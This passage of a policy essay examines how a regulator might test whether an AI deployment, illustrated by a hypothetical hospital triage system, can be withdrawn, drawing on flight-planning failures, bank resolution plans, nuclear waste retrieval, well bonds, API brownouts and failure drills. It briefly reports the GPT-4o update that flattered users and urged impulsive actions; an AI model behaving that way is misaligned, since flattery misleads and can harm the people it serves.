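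The fallback may exist but be far too small. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British airspace shut down because of the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains that the route included two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, and the software mistook one for the other. The backup system made the same mistake with the same plan, and both systems shut down within about 20 seconds.

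The operator said that the remaining fallback, manual entry, allowed safe service to continue, and the review agreed, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, against 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, which is a fallback capacity of about 8% by the hospital's measure. One control centre had seven terminals, enough to correct the few plans that the computer normally rejected. Another had terminals but no staff trained to enter a complete plan. The engineer on duty was at home and took 90 minutes to reach work, according to The Independent. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and cost airlines about £65 million.

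A written plan could have truthfully named the manual terminals as the fallback and said that the fallback was safe. A regulator should be suspicious of a plan that doesn't state how much work the fallback can handle per hour, especially if its everyday job is much smaller than the one it would have to take over. The hospital's equivalent might be two nurses who re-sort a handful of disputed cases each day and are listed in the rollback plan as the manual triage team.

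A developer that can't make part of a deployment reversible can leave that part to another company. Suppose the triage company sells its scores through the firm that runs the hospital's patient records. The records firm deletes the old triage forms, rebuilds its screens around the scores and retrains the staff. The triage company can then accurately tell the gate that its product stores no data and can be disconnected in a minute. Something similar happened when the Pentagon removed Claude, because much of the rebuilding fell to Palantir and other contractors rather than to Anthropic. Companies can end up in this arrangement without planning it, since selling through partners is normal and the partner often knows the hospital better. But the regulator should check whether every company that would have to do work or lose money in a withdrawal has signed the withdrawal plan. If one hasn't,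 the application leaves out that company's work or losses.

A large change can also pass in small pieces. Suppose the gate rejects any update that reduces fallback capacity by more than 3%. The triage software first suggests an urgency level, then fills it in by default, then hides the manual form behind a menu, and so on through eight updates. If each one reduces the capacity by exactly 3%, what remains is

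0.97⁸ = 0.78

or 78% of the original, which is below the hospital's threshold of 80%, although every update passed. Harmless changes can also interact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the flattering update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. The tests that OpenAI ran before launch did not reveal the problem either. Its evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so the company launched it even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

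A run of successful small updates can make people less careful about the next one. CrowdStrike had released four updates of the same type between March and April 2024 without trouble, and it cited that record as one reason it trusted the update that failed in July. Small steps are still good engineering, and CrowdStrike promised afterwards to send future updates to a few machines first. The trouble comes from a moving baseline, because the total change can grow without limit if each application compares the new version only with the previous one and never with the hospital before adoption.

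Finally, a developer can count a failure as reversed once the system is working again, even if its effects on people continue. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which is quick for a service that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million users a week. But OpenAI said the faulty version had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If it had encouraged someone to quit a job on the Saturday, the rollback on the Monday would not have restored that job. The British flight-planning system was working again about seven hours after it failed, but many passengers were still dealing with the disruption days later.

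For the triage system, the developer might restore last month's version and report the service as available. The hospital would still have many waiting patients ranked by the faulty version, and perhaps a records system that could no longer read last month's format. Reports such as "version restored" or "99% of sensors online" describe the state of the software but don't measure the work people were trying to do. Counting the patients sorted per hour before and after the rollback would give a better indication of recovery.

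### How an average hides a weak fallback

The hospital's table had a separate threshold for each measure. A regulator comparing dozens of products might prefer to combine everything into one score between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is the average of four components, and a product needs 0.7 to pass. The triage company can roll back in seconds, has complete documentation and lets customers export all their data, so it scores 1.0 on each of those. Its customers' fallback scores 0.1. The average is

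(1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.775

and the product passes. It would pass even with no fallback at all, because the other three components would still bring the average to 0.75. The gate therefore gives this developer no reason to spend anything on the most expensive component, which is also the one that patients depend on if the software disappears.

Giving the fallback more weight helps only up to a point. If the other three scores were perfect, the fallback would need more than a third of the total weight for a score of 0.1 to fail the product. Even with half the weight, a fallback score of 0.4 would pass. Under a rule based on the lowest component, the 0.1 would fail the product however good its documentation was.

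But the lowest-component rule can block a sound release because of one noisy measure. Suppose the true fallback score is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, but the score is measured in a single drill, with normally distributed random error and a standard deviation of 0.05. The drill might score low because two experienced nurses are on holiday that week, for example. The measured score will fall below 0.7 about 16% of the time, and the product will then fail however good the rest of it is. If the gate used an average instead and the other three scores were perfect, the error would hardly affect the result.

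The risk of rejecting a sound product under the lowest-component rule grows with the number of noisy measures. If all four components have a true score of 0.75 and the same independent error, at least one will fall below 0.7 about half the time, whereas their average will do so only about 2% of the time. With eight such components, the rule would reject a sound product about three times in four. The lowest of several noisy scores is too low on average, just as the highest is too high, which is the reason Singh and colleagues gave for inflated leaderboard scores. A regulator who keeps adding measures to catch each new trick will therefore reject more good systems, unless each measure is precise.

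A developer that had narrowly failed could reasonably ask to repeat the drill, but allowing repeats would help unsound releases pass as well as sound ones. With the same random error, a product whose true fallback score is 0.65 would pass a single drill about 16% of the time. If its developer could run five drills and submit only the best, it would pass about 58% of the time without having improved. The hospital network would therefore need to know how many drills the developer had run, as well as the best result.

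## What similar requirements achieved in banking, waste disposal and oil drilling

A reversibility gate would be new for AI, but other industries have worked under similar requirements for years. Large banks have to plan for their own failure, and banks in the EU also have to plan how they would leave their computing suppliers. France's nuclear waste agency has to be able to retrieve the waste it buries. Companies that drill for oil on US federal land have to put up money for the clean-up before they start. For each requirement, the designer of an AI gate would want to know what companies had to show, who checked it, whether anyone ever had to use these preparations, and whether the requirement delayed anything useful.

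### Banks that plan for their own failure

A resolution plan, often called a living will, describes how a court or regulator could wind down a failing bank without destabilizing the rest of the financial system. Under the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets had to submit such plans periodically to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) (Mondaq, 2016). The plans had to show that ordinary bankruptcy would work for this purpose.

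In August 2014 the two agencies told 11 large banks that their early plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers and trading partners would behave in a crisis, and that the banks had not simplified their structures enough to make a wind-down practical. The FDIC formally found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not. The law required a joint finding before the agencies could impose penalties, so the banks got a warning and another chance to submit plans.

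In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found the living wills of five of the eight banks under review not credible. The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Find Certain Bank Living Wills ‘Not Credible’* (2016). The agencies disagreed about whether two other banks' plans would work. The Federal Reserve (2016) announced that it alone had rejected Morgan Stanley's plan and the FDIC alone had rejected Goldman Sachs's, so neither bank faced a joint finding.

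American Banker's *Megabanks Bomb Living Will Tests, Only Citi Passes* reported faults ranging from too little ready cash to services shared by a bank's separate companies. Shared services are easy to overlook. If one company in a banking group runs the computers for all the others and goes bankrupt, the healthy companies lose their computers too. A hospital would have the same problem if its bed-management software stopped working whenever the triage system did.

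The five banks had until 1 October 2016 to fix their plans or face stricter rules. If they still had no acceptable plan by October 2018, the agencies could move towards breaking them up, according to Truthout's *FDIC, Fed Rulings Could See Five Too Big to Fail Wall Street*. Four banks succeeded. Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Wells fails revised living will plans* (2016). The agencies barred it from buying non-bank companies until it corrected the other two, which it did the following spring.

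The agencies also issued new guidance for the 2017 plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had urged them to publish the framework they used to judge a plan, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. Companies can learn from published criteria what to fix but also, by Goodhart's law, what they can safely neglect. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* included letters that described what was wrong with each bank's plan and what the bank had to do about it. Such letters are harder to satisfy by rewriting the plan, because they require particular changes in the bank itself.

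The banks kept lending and trading while they rewrote their plans, because closing a large bank over a bad closure plan would have caused the trouble the plan was meant to prevent. A gate before release avoids that problem because nobody depends on the system yet.

### Why Switzerland left its plan unused

The first real test came in Switzerland, where the financial regulator, FINMA, assessed the largest banks' plans every year. Credit Suisse earned full marks for its resolution planning months before it had to be rescued, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023), which covered planning up to the end of 2022, found that Credit Suisse and UBS had both made further progress.

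Credit Suisse's customers then withdrew their money. FINMA (2023) blamed their loss of confidence on poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors, and concluded that the withdrawals had put the bank at risk of immediate insolvency. The bank had met the legal requirements for capital and liquidity, but neither buffer could contain the panic, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Credit Suisse crisis FINMA report on lessons learned*. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which reviewed the episode for the Swiss government, wrote that on 19 March 2023 Credit Suisse became the first bank of global importance to face imminent resolution.

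The prepared resolution would have turned much of the bank's debt into shares, so that its lenders paid for the rescue, and kept the bank open while new managers restructured it. The authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, because they feared that a resolution might set off a wider panic. No country had tried one on a bank of this size, and the failures of several American banks that month had already made investors nervous. A sale to UBS seemed more likely to reassure customers by Monday morning.

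The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the largest economies, concluded that the takeover of Credit Suisse had preserved stability, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). It also thought that a resolution had been possible under the existing rules, finews.asia's *FSB* reports. The board's review pointed to obstacles, including American securities law, which complicated converting debt into shares, and the need for public money to keep a restructured bank supplied with cash. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later credited the takeover with helping to prevent a global crisis, Wenger (2025) reports in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*. The inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's own managers.

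The plan probably had some value. FINMA's chief executive at the time, Urban Angehrn, argued in a FINMA statement (2023) that the preparations had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier. He was defending a system his own agency ran, but having a second option may well have helped the government in its talks with UBS. Nobody can check whether the resolution would have succeeded.

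The plan's full marks did not predict whether officials would dare to use it. Their willingness to do so was u in the earlier calculation of the value of being able to withdraw a system, where u is the probability that whoever is in charge acts once the harm is known. A hospital network could have an excellent plan for returning to manual triage, but its managers might still reject it on a busy winter weekend because they had never tried it on all six departments at once.

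The takeover also left Switzerland with one large international bank instead of two, so if UBS fails, the authorities can't sell it to a domestic rival of similar size. A hospital network would be in the same position if its triage supplier were bought by the supplier's only competitor.

### Leaving a computing supplier

European banks' plans for leaving their computing suppliers are a closer match for AI, because a bank that rents software from another company has much the same problem as the hospital. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have a documented exit plan for computing services that support a critical or important function. Firms must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. They must also identify alternatives and show that they could move the work and data to another supplier, or back in-house,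 without disrupting their customers.

Before DORA took effect in January 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, already had evidence of weak plans. In data for 2023, the ECB (2024) found that 21% of banks reported weaknesses in how they had designed and carried out their contingency and exit plans. Another 12% reported shortcomings in monitoring their suppliers, and 8% had no comprehensive framework for outsourcing risk. The true shares are probably higher, because the banks reported these weaknesses themselves and a bank that has never tested its plan may not know that it is weak.

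The ECB has since tried to raise the standard. Its *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (2025) explains how it expects banks to manage the risk, and gives the deficiencies it had found in outsourcing as one reason for publishing the guide. The ECB also reviews outsourcing and inspects it on site. PwC Legal lists cloud dependence among the subjects of the ECB's follow-up work on DORA for 2026. The 21% figure predates DORA, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

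Banks can also test the wrong thing. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns that firms often confuse a disaster-recovery test with an exit test. A disaster-recovery test shows whether a service comes back after a failure, often on the same supplier's machines in another building, while an exit test shows whether the bank could manage permanently without that supplier. The Australian government's rollback rule for AI has the same gap.

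RegTech Analyst names three things that matter for an exit: the contract's terms on notice and support, how long the bank's function can tolerate an outage, and how long the move takes. If a supplier can end its contract with six months' notice, but the bank needs ten months to move the data, rebuild the controls and get security approval, the bank would lose the service for four months. It could perhaps tolerate an outage of only four hours. Comparing the contract with the project plan would reveal this gap, which even a flawless recovery test would miss.

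Supervision does not seem to have kept banks away from the cloud. Their spending on it rose by 21% in 2023, when about a fifth of them admitted to weak exit plans. This might partly reassure critics who fear that a strict AI gate would discourage adoption. But spending may have grown because supervisors let banks become more dependent on the cloud before the banks had shown that they could leave it.

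### A repository that France must be able to reopen

Cigéo is a planned repository for 83,000 cubic metres of France's most dangerous radioactive waste, about 500 metres down in a layer of clay near the village of Bure. French law requires the repository to be reversible and defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating it in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026), a report for the French parliament's science and technology office, lists four components of reversibility: gradual construction, flexible operation, the ability to adapt the site, and the ability to retrieve the waste packages.

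This definition sets no maximum time or cost for retrieval. When the Senate debated it in 2016, Ronan Dantec, a senator who opposed the bill, warned that it might be hopelessly vague. The engineering requirements are more specific. Packages must be robust and come in standard sizes, with enough space around each one for a machine to grip it. The storage tunnels must withstand the pressure of the clay for more than 100 years. The metal packaging will rust, so robots may have to clean it before moving a package, and the robots must still work by then.

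Amblard and Salmon explain that retrieval becomes harder with each step towards closing the site and ends with final closure. This difficulty is partly deliberate, because the rock contains the waste without human intervention once the site is closed, whereas an open site needs generations of people to ventilate, monitor and repair it. Removing packages also exposes workers to radiation and could cause fires or other accidents. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national board that reviews the research, told parliament that any decision to retrieve waste would therefore have to be justified.

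A similar conflict could arise in a hospital. Every shift that nurses spend sorting patients by hand keeps them in practice, but if the triage system is better, patients on that shift get worse care. France has planned in advance when retrieval will become harder, and only an act of parliament can authorise final closure, whereas in a hospital a system mostly becomes entrenched without anyone deciding that it should. A gate could change that by requiring the network's board to vote before any step that was hard to undo, such as dropping manual triage from nurses' training.

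Cigéo had no construction licence in September 2026. Andra, the French waste agency, applied for one in January 2023. The nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, gave its formal opinion in *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), and told the Assemblée nationale that the application was ready for a public inquiry but that Andra would have to supply more evidence at later stages. The inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026 and drew 1,528 contributions in favour and 1,548 against. In September the inquiry commission recommended approval with two reservations, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo : L’avis favorable de la commission d’enquête*. The commission wants parliament to receive a review of reversibility every five years, and wants the pilot phase limited to 6,000 packages and a restricted underground area.

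The government is expected to consult the regulator and France's highest administrative court on a draft licence, with a decision likely in 2027. The pilot phase would begin around 2050. According to Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), Andra would report on the results after the pilot phase, and the government would present a bill adapting the conditions of reversibility. Only then could the regulator authorise full operation. The first high-level waste would not go underground until about 2080, and the site might operate until 2150 or later.

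Cigéo holds no waste yet, so no one has retrieved a package from it. Late in 2026 Andra was still building a full-scale model of a storage tunnel in its underground laboratory, according to its *Cigéo : toucher du doigt la réalité des alvéoles MA-VL*. Funding may be a bigger gap than engineering. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires : avis favorable de la commission d'enquête pour Cigéo* (2026), which carries an AFP report, puts the project's cost at €33.36 billion and notes that nobody has funded the retrieval of packages. Future generations would have the right to reverse the decision but would have to pay for retrieval themselves.

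It is hard to tell how much the condition has delayed the project. The pilot phase will start nearly 60 years after France passed its first law on the subject in 1991, but finding a site, studying the clay and overcoming local opposition would have taken decades anyway.

### Clean-up bonds that don't cover the clean-up

A company must give the Bureau of Land Management a bond, either money or an insurer's guarantee, before drilling for oil or gas on federal land in the United States. The company gets the bond back after it plugs the well and restores the land. If the company goes bankrupt or abandons the well, the bureau uses the bond for the clean-up, and taxpayers usually cover any shortfall.

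The bonds have been far too small. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019) found that the bureau held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well in 2018, while a cheap clean-up typically cost about $20,000 and an expensive one about $145,000. Of the bonds GAO could match to wells, 84% would not have covered the clean-up even at the lower cost. The minimum bond amounts dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and no one had adjusted them for inflation. Wells had also become deeper and more expensive to plug.

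A bond that is too small also gives the company a reason not to clean up. Suppose a company has 100 wells in one state and has posted the old statewide minimum bond of $25,000. At the bureau's average estimate of $71,000 per well, cleaning up would cost $7.1 million and recover the $25,000, while walking away would lose only the $25,000. The company would still be legally responsible for the wells, but it couldn't pay for the cleanup if it had no money left. If the bond were larger than the cleanup bill, even a company that cared only about money would do the work to get the bond back.

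The statewide minimum also stayed the same however many wells the company drilled, so the 101st well would add $71,000 to the eventual bill without increasing the bond. GAO pointed out that a bond that rose with each new well and fell with each one plugged would reward companies for cleaning up promptly. National bonds were the worst in this respect, covering an average of 295 wells in 2024 with $671 for each, according to bureau figures quoted by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

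In 2024 the bureau raised the minimums and abolished national bonds. In June 2026 it proposed restoring the old minimums. The table compares these minimums with clean-up costs from Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), which calculated the costs from the government's average cost per well and the number of wells on each bond.

| | Bond for one lease | Bond for one state |
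|---|---|---|
| Minimum before 2024, proposed again in 2026 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Minimum under the 2024 rule | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Median clean-up cost of the wells covered | $71,000 | $497,000 |
| Average clean-up cost of the wells covered | $994,000 | $4,686,000 |

The 2024 minimums are about right for a typical bond but cover only 11% to 15% of the average bill, because a few companies have very large numbers of wells. A flat minimum therefore burdens small companies much more than big ones. Many reversibility thresholds could have the same fault. For example, a requirement to keep 20 trained people on call for a withdrawal might ruin a developer with one hospital as a customer but be trivial for a developer with 500.

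The Bureau of Land Management wants lower minimum bonds because, it argues, high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling. Its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that the bureau can still raise individual bonds when it reviews them, and that it has made those reviews stricter since GAO's criticism. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), small companies had complained that the 2024 levels were a serious financial barrier and that the insurance market did not help them enough. These are forecasts and complaints, not measurements of lost drilling, and the 2024 rule was still being phased in. The bureau's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* had already postponed the deadline for existing statewide bonds to June 2027.

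The bureau could already raise individual bonds before 2024, yet 82% of them stayed at the minimum, which is evidence against relying on reviews. If an AI regulator set a low threshold and promised to tighten it for risky products, most products would probably stay at the low threshold too.

Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the old minimums would leave $6.2 billion of future clean-up costs uncovered, but taxpayers would owe that sum only if every company abandoned every well, and so far most have not. In April 2019 the bureau listed 296 of more than 96,000 wells as orphaned, meaning that their owners had left them without enough money for the clean-up. The watchdog cites a much higher estimate of at least 15,913 on federal and tribal land at the end of 2021. Neither count shows how much taxpayers will eventually owe, because many wells are still producing and their clean-up bills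 have not yet come due. A pilot of an AI system would be just as uninformative about reversibility if it ended while everybody was still happy with the product.

### What carries over to AI

| Requirement | What companies must show | Who checks | Use in a real exit | Effect on useful activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank resolution | A workable plan for winding down the bank | Financial regulators | Swiss authorities chose a takeover instead | Banks kept operating while they fixed their plans |
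| Computing exit plans | A tested plan for leaving a supplier | Financial supervisors | Little public evidence | Cloud spending kept growing |
| Cigéo | That later generations can change course and retrieve waste | Nuclear regulator, review board and parliament | No waste underground yet | Long delay, with many causes |
| Well bonds | Money for the clean-up | Bureau of Land Management | Bonds often fell short | Small companies complained, but the loss of drilling is unmeasured |

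Each of these requirements has an official checker outside the company, which OpenAI's internal release process lacks. Such a checker can be useful without closing anything down. The American bank regulators named the faults, set a deadline and had penalties ready, and four of the five banks fixed their plans within months. Outside checkers can still have ties to the industry. The president of France's nuclear regulator stepped aside from all questions of waste because he had previously worked at Andra, and Maxime Amblard, who co-wrote the report for parliament, has suspended his contract with the nuclear company Framatome while he is a deputy. An AI gate could require its assessors to disclose such ties and step aside in the same way.

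Cigéo's pilot phase would also translate well to AI. A cap of 6,000 packages limits how much waste anyone might have to bring back up if the pilot goes badly. The hospital network would similarly cap the number of departments using the triage system, and could lift the cap only after nurses had shown that they could work without it. The lesson from the well bonds is that somebody has to raise any requirement expressed in money or staff as the number of users grows.

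Other features don't carry over to AI. A bank, a well or a repository has an owner whom the regulator can find. Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and then nobody can recall the copies or list who has them. A developer that offers its model over the internet can cut off access, but it may not know which hospitals depend on the model through another company's product. It would be hard for a regulator to ask those hospitals for exit plans if it didn't know about them either.

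AI systems can also change much faster than regulators in these industries work. A review every five years may suit a repository that will operate for more than a century, but a triage system that changes every month would go through 60 versions before its first review. The bank regulators needed more than two years after their first warning to get acceptable plans from four banks, and an AI developer might replace its product several times in that period.

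One advantage of AI is that a developer can cut off access much faster than anyone can wind down a bank. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone on the day the order came. But resolution plans exist largely to slow a failure down, so that people can still get paid while the authorities sort out the bank. A hospital would usually want the same from a triage company that was going out of business, perhaps 90 days of continued service while the hospital called nurses back and retrained them. But if the software had started to miss heart attacks, the hospital would want it off within the hour. An exit plan for AI therefore has to cover both slow and sudden withdrawal, and the ability to cut off access quickly helps only with sudden withdrawal.

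Regulators also know much more about the cost of plugging a well than about the cost of removing an AI system. The Bureau of Land Management had estimates for thousands of wells whose owners had gone bankrupt, and even so the costs ranged from about $3,000 to $603,000 per well. Anyone setting a clean-up figure for the triage system today would have to base it on a handful of pilots. An inspector can also check that a well has been plugged, but it is less obvious when a nurse's judgement has been restored.

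## Testing withdrawal before and after release

A withdrawal drill at the hospital network could go as follows.

1. Before the drill, the network writes down where the system ends and which of its effects staff must undo. The list might include the bed-management software that reads the triage scores, and the patients whom the system has already ranked. Without a list, the developer could say afterwards that whatever failed was never part of its product.
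2. Someone other than the developer chooses the scenario, meaning the department, the week, the staff on duty and the reason for the withdrawal. The developer would probably choose a quiet week in the department with the most experienced nurses.
3. The network removes the system for a limited group, such as one department for one day, and keeps a way to switch it back on within minutes.
4. Observers count how many patients the nurses sort per hour and how many they misjudge, and time how long the department takes to work safely again. They go on counting for a while after the system returns.
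5. The network repeats the drill as use grows. The first drill takes place in the pilot department, before wider release. Later ones might follow each time the number of departments doubles, and at least once a year in any case, because experienced nurses leave even when no new department joins.

The departments that lose the system should be chosen by lottery. If departments could volunteer, the ones that had kept up manual triage would probably come forward first. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, makes a similar point. Because people choose when to adopt a tool, comparisons between adopters and everyone else are biased, whereas a sudden loss of access affects all users at once.

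### Declared and demonstrated recovery

People often call a change reversible because an undo command exists. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested such claims for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a computer, such as by editing files or changing databases. Their November preprint covers single actions, not whole deployments, but it shows how what an undo is said to restore can differ from what it actually restores. It sorts actions into five classes.

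| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back as it was | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
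| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the consequence | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the whole earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of what happened may satisfy the first condition but neither of the others.

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 tools that agents use and classified each one. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. The register listed 31 tools as restorable, but he agreed about only one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. Neither set of ratings was independent, so the disagreement doesn't measure the register's accuracy. Some of it came from different assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether outsiders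 might see the change. The hospital network and its developer could disagree about the word "reversible" in the same way, so they should agree on what it covers before the drill.

The preprint also describes experiments in undoing particular actions. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly, but it erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Another method, which compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, kept the colleague's work in all four. When both edits were on the same line, that method stopped and left the file unchanged.

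In a similar case, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look just as it had at the start, but it also deleted that person's row. Hospital staff could make the same mistake by restoring patient records from the day before adoption, which would erase two years of nurses' notes along with the triage scores. A drill therefore has to check that the system's effects are gone and that people's later work is still there.

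Other recoveries worked only in some cases. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, has a command that undoes a recorded change. It ordinarily worked, but when a programmer was halfway through merging two versions, it lost the markers that Git uses to track the merge. Text typed into a plain box on a web page came back when the researchers reopened a closed tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor came back in none of the three browsers.

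All these tests used made-up files and databases on local machines. Waghmare and Sufi picked the tests to probe particular claims, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in real use. The later edits came one at a time, and no outsiders were involved. Whole deployments are probably harder to undo than the changes in these tests, because restoring a backup doesn't reverse changes in how people work, such as a nurse's habits.

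### Brownouts

Software companies already test withdrawals before making them permanent. Before retiring an API, an interface through which other programs use its service, a company may switch the API off for a few hours or days, which programmers call a brownout. Willison's *Deactivating an API, one step at a time* recommends brownouts several months before the final removal because they get the attention of customers who don't read emails. In *Deprecation of Legacy API*, on a materials-science forum, a user called pietrof wrote that his group had hit a brownout and was now planning its move to the new API. The remaining brownouts there were due to last three days and then a week. Snyk's *Scheduled brownouts for the List All Projects v1 API endpoint* (2023) planned shorter ones of one, two and four hours.

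A brownout can also lead a company to postpone a removal. GitHub (2022) planned to switch off part of an old API for 12 hours on 1 March and 24 hours on 8 March, and to remove it on 15 March. Three days after the first brownout, GitHub's *Paused* (2022) announced that the results had changed the company's understanding of the impact, and that the removal would be put off for months. GitHub did not say what it had found, but some customers had evidently not switched to the replacement, which had been available since early 2020.

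Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021) announced a similar exercise for an outdated way of logging in to email. In 2022 the company would switch this login method off for selected customers for 12 to 48 hours, though they could opt out beforehand or switch it back on themselves. In *Important Update*, Kristopher Bash (2025) warned Microsoft's customers to expect one or two test outages of 8 to 24 hours before the company retired another interface.

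The opt-out keeps a brownout from doing serious harm, but it would distort a measurement, because the customers with the most to lose are the most likely to use it. At a release gate, a department that opted out should count as not having shown that it could manage without the system.

The company running a brownout has a replacement ready and wants to hurry customers towards it, whereas the hospital running a withdrawal drill has to fall back on its own nurses. The hospital therefore also needs to learn how well they work without the AI.

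### Google's failure drills

Google tests how people cope without the systems they rely on. Its engineers started the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Once a year, over several days, they deliberately break important systems and business processes. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how they also keep key staff, experts and managers from taking part, to see whether everyone else can cope. A hospital could run a similar test without the only nurse who remembers where the paper forms are.

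The drills showed that some written plans did not work in practice. Google had a documented plan for emergency communications, but in the first drill only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. In another exercise, a data centre had to run on backup generators and buy diesel without the usual approvals. Nobody there knew where to find the procedure for emergency spending, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

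Some fallbacks failed because they depended on what had just been taken offline. In a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters, engineers took down a data centre, and some teams moved their services to the computers on their desks. Those computers were in the earthquake zone too, so the organisers disconnected them. A system for tracking approvals switched over correctly, but everyone who could approve anything was at the disconnected headquarters. The hospital might find that its plan for calling in extra nurses relied on a telephone list stored in the triage software.

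Google's teams at first wrote their own tests, which were safe but sometimes not very useful. A central technical team now designs the major tests and reviews the rest, and every test has a plan for reversing it. Teams that already know they would fail can say so and skip the outage, but no team can claim a pass without going through the test. Hospitals could use the same rule. A department whose nurses can't yet triage by hand could report that it would fail and skip the test, since it would learn little from the disruption.

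Other outages at Google are meant to stop people from becoming too dependent on a service. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe a set of servers that Google intended only for testing, with support staff who could take a working day to respond. Because the servers rarely failed, teams began running important services on them, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. Now the owners warn users and then block nearly all of them for several hours each quarter, unblocking them quickly if something serious breaks. This shows the owners which services shouldn't be there, and they help move them. According to O'Reilly's *Service Level Objectives*, Google began planned outages of Chubby, an internal service that had been more reliable than promised, for the same reason.

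The triage system could have the same problem. If it worked perfectly for three years, other departments would start building on its scores without telling anyone. Interrupting it every quarter would reveal these dependencies while there were only a few. It wouldn't reveal everything, since organisers can only test the failures they think of. Google had been running its drills for years before Hurricane Sandy, but Network Computing quotes a member of its staff as saying that the storm "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

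### What a one-day drill misses

People can get through a day without a system by postponing whatever they need it for. Skovik's *API brownout*, a software vendor's guide for customers, treats this as an advantage. The vendor switches off an old API for 24 hours, which should be long enough for customers to notice but too short to disrupt their work. If an employee's record fails to transfer during the brownout, it goes through the next day, which it could not do if the API had been removed permanently.

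Some evidence suggests that people postpone work during AI outages. *AIDA* (2026) compares records of these outages with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade. During hours when OpenAI's services were down, developers released about a third fewer new trading programs of one type (95% confidence interval 6% to 52% fewer). In a separate comparison of isolated outages, releases fell and then rose to about twice the usual rate over an equal period afterwards, though this estimate is very uncertain. Programs already running traded as much as usual, so counting only trades would have shown no dependence on AI.

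*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. One participant admitted putting things off until the study was over. Another would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Others worked overtime or settled for worse writing. The group was small, and most were students or in their twenties, but the study shows how a short test can make people look less dependent than they are.

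The hospital can't postpone its emergency patients, but it can postpone other things. On the invented figures for the triage system, nurses working by hand leave 150 patients a day for doctors from the wards. At 10 minutes each, these patients take up

150 × 10 minutes = 25 hours

of doctors' time. For one day, the doctors can put off some of their ward work. After 30 days they would be 750 hours behind. The observers should therefore record overtime and postponed work as well as patients sorted, and keep measuring until the department has caught up.

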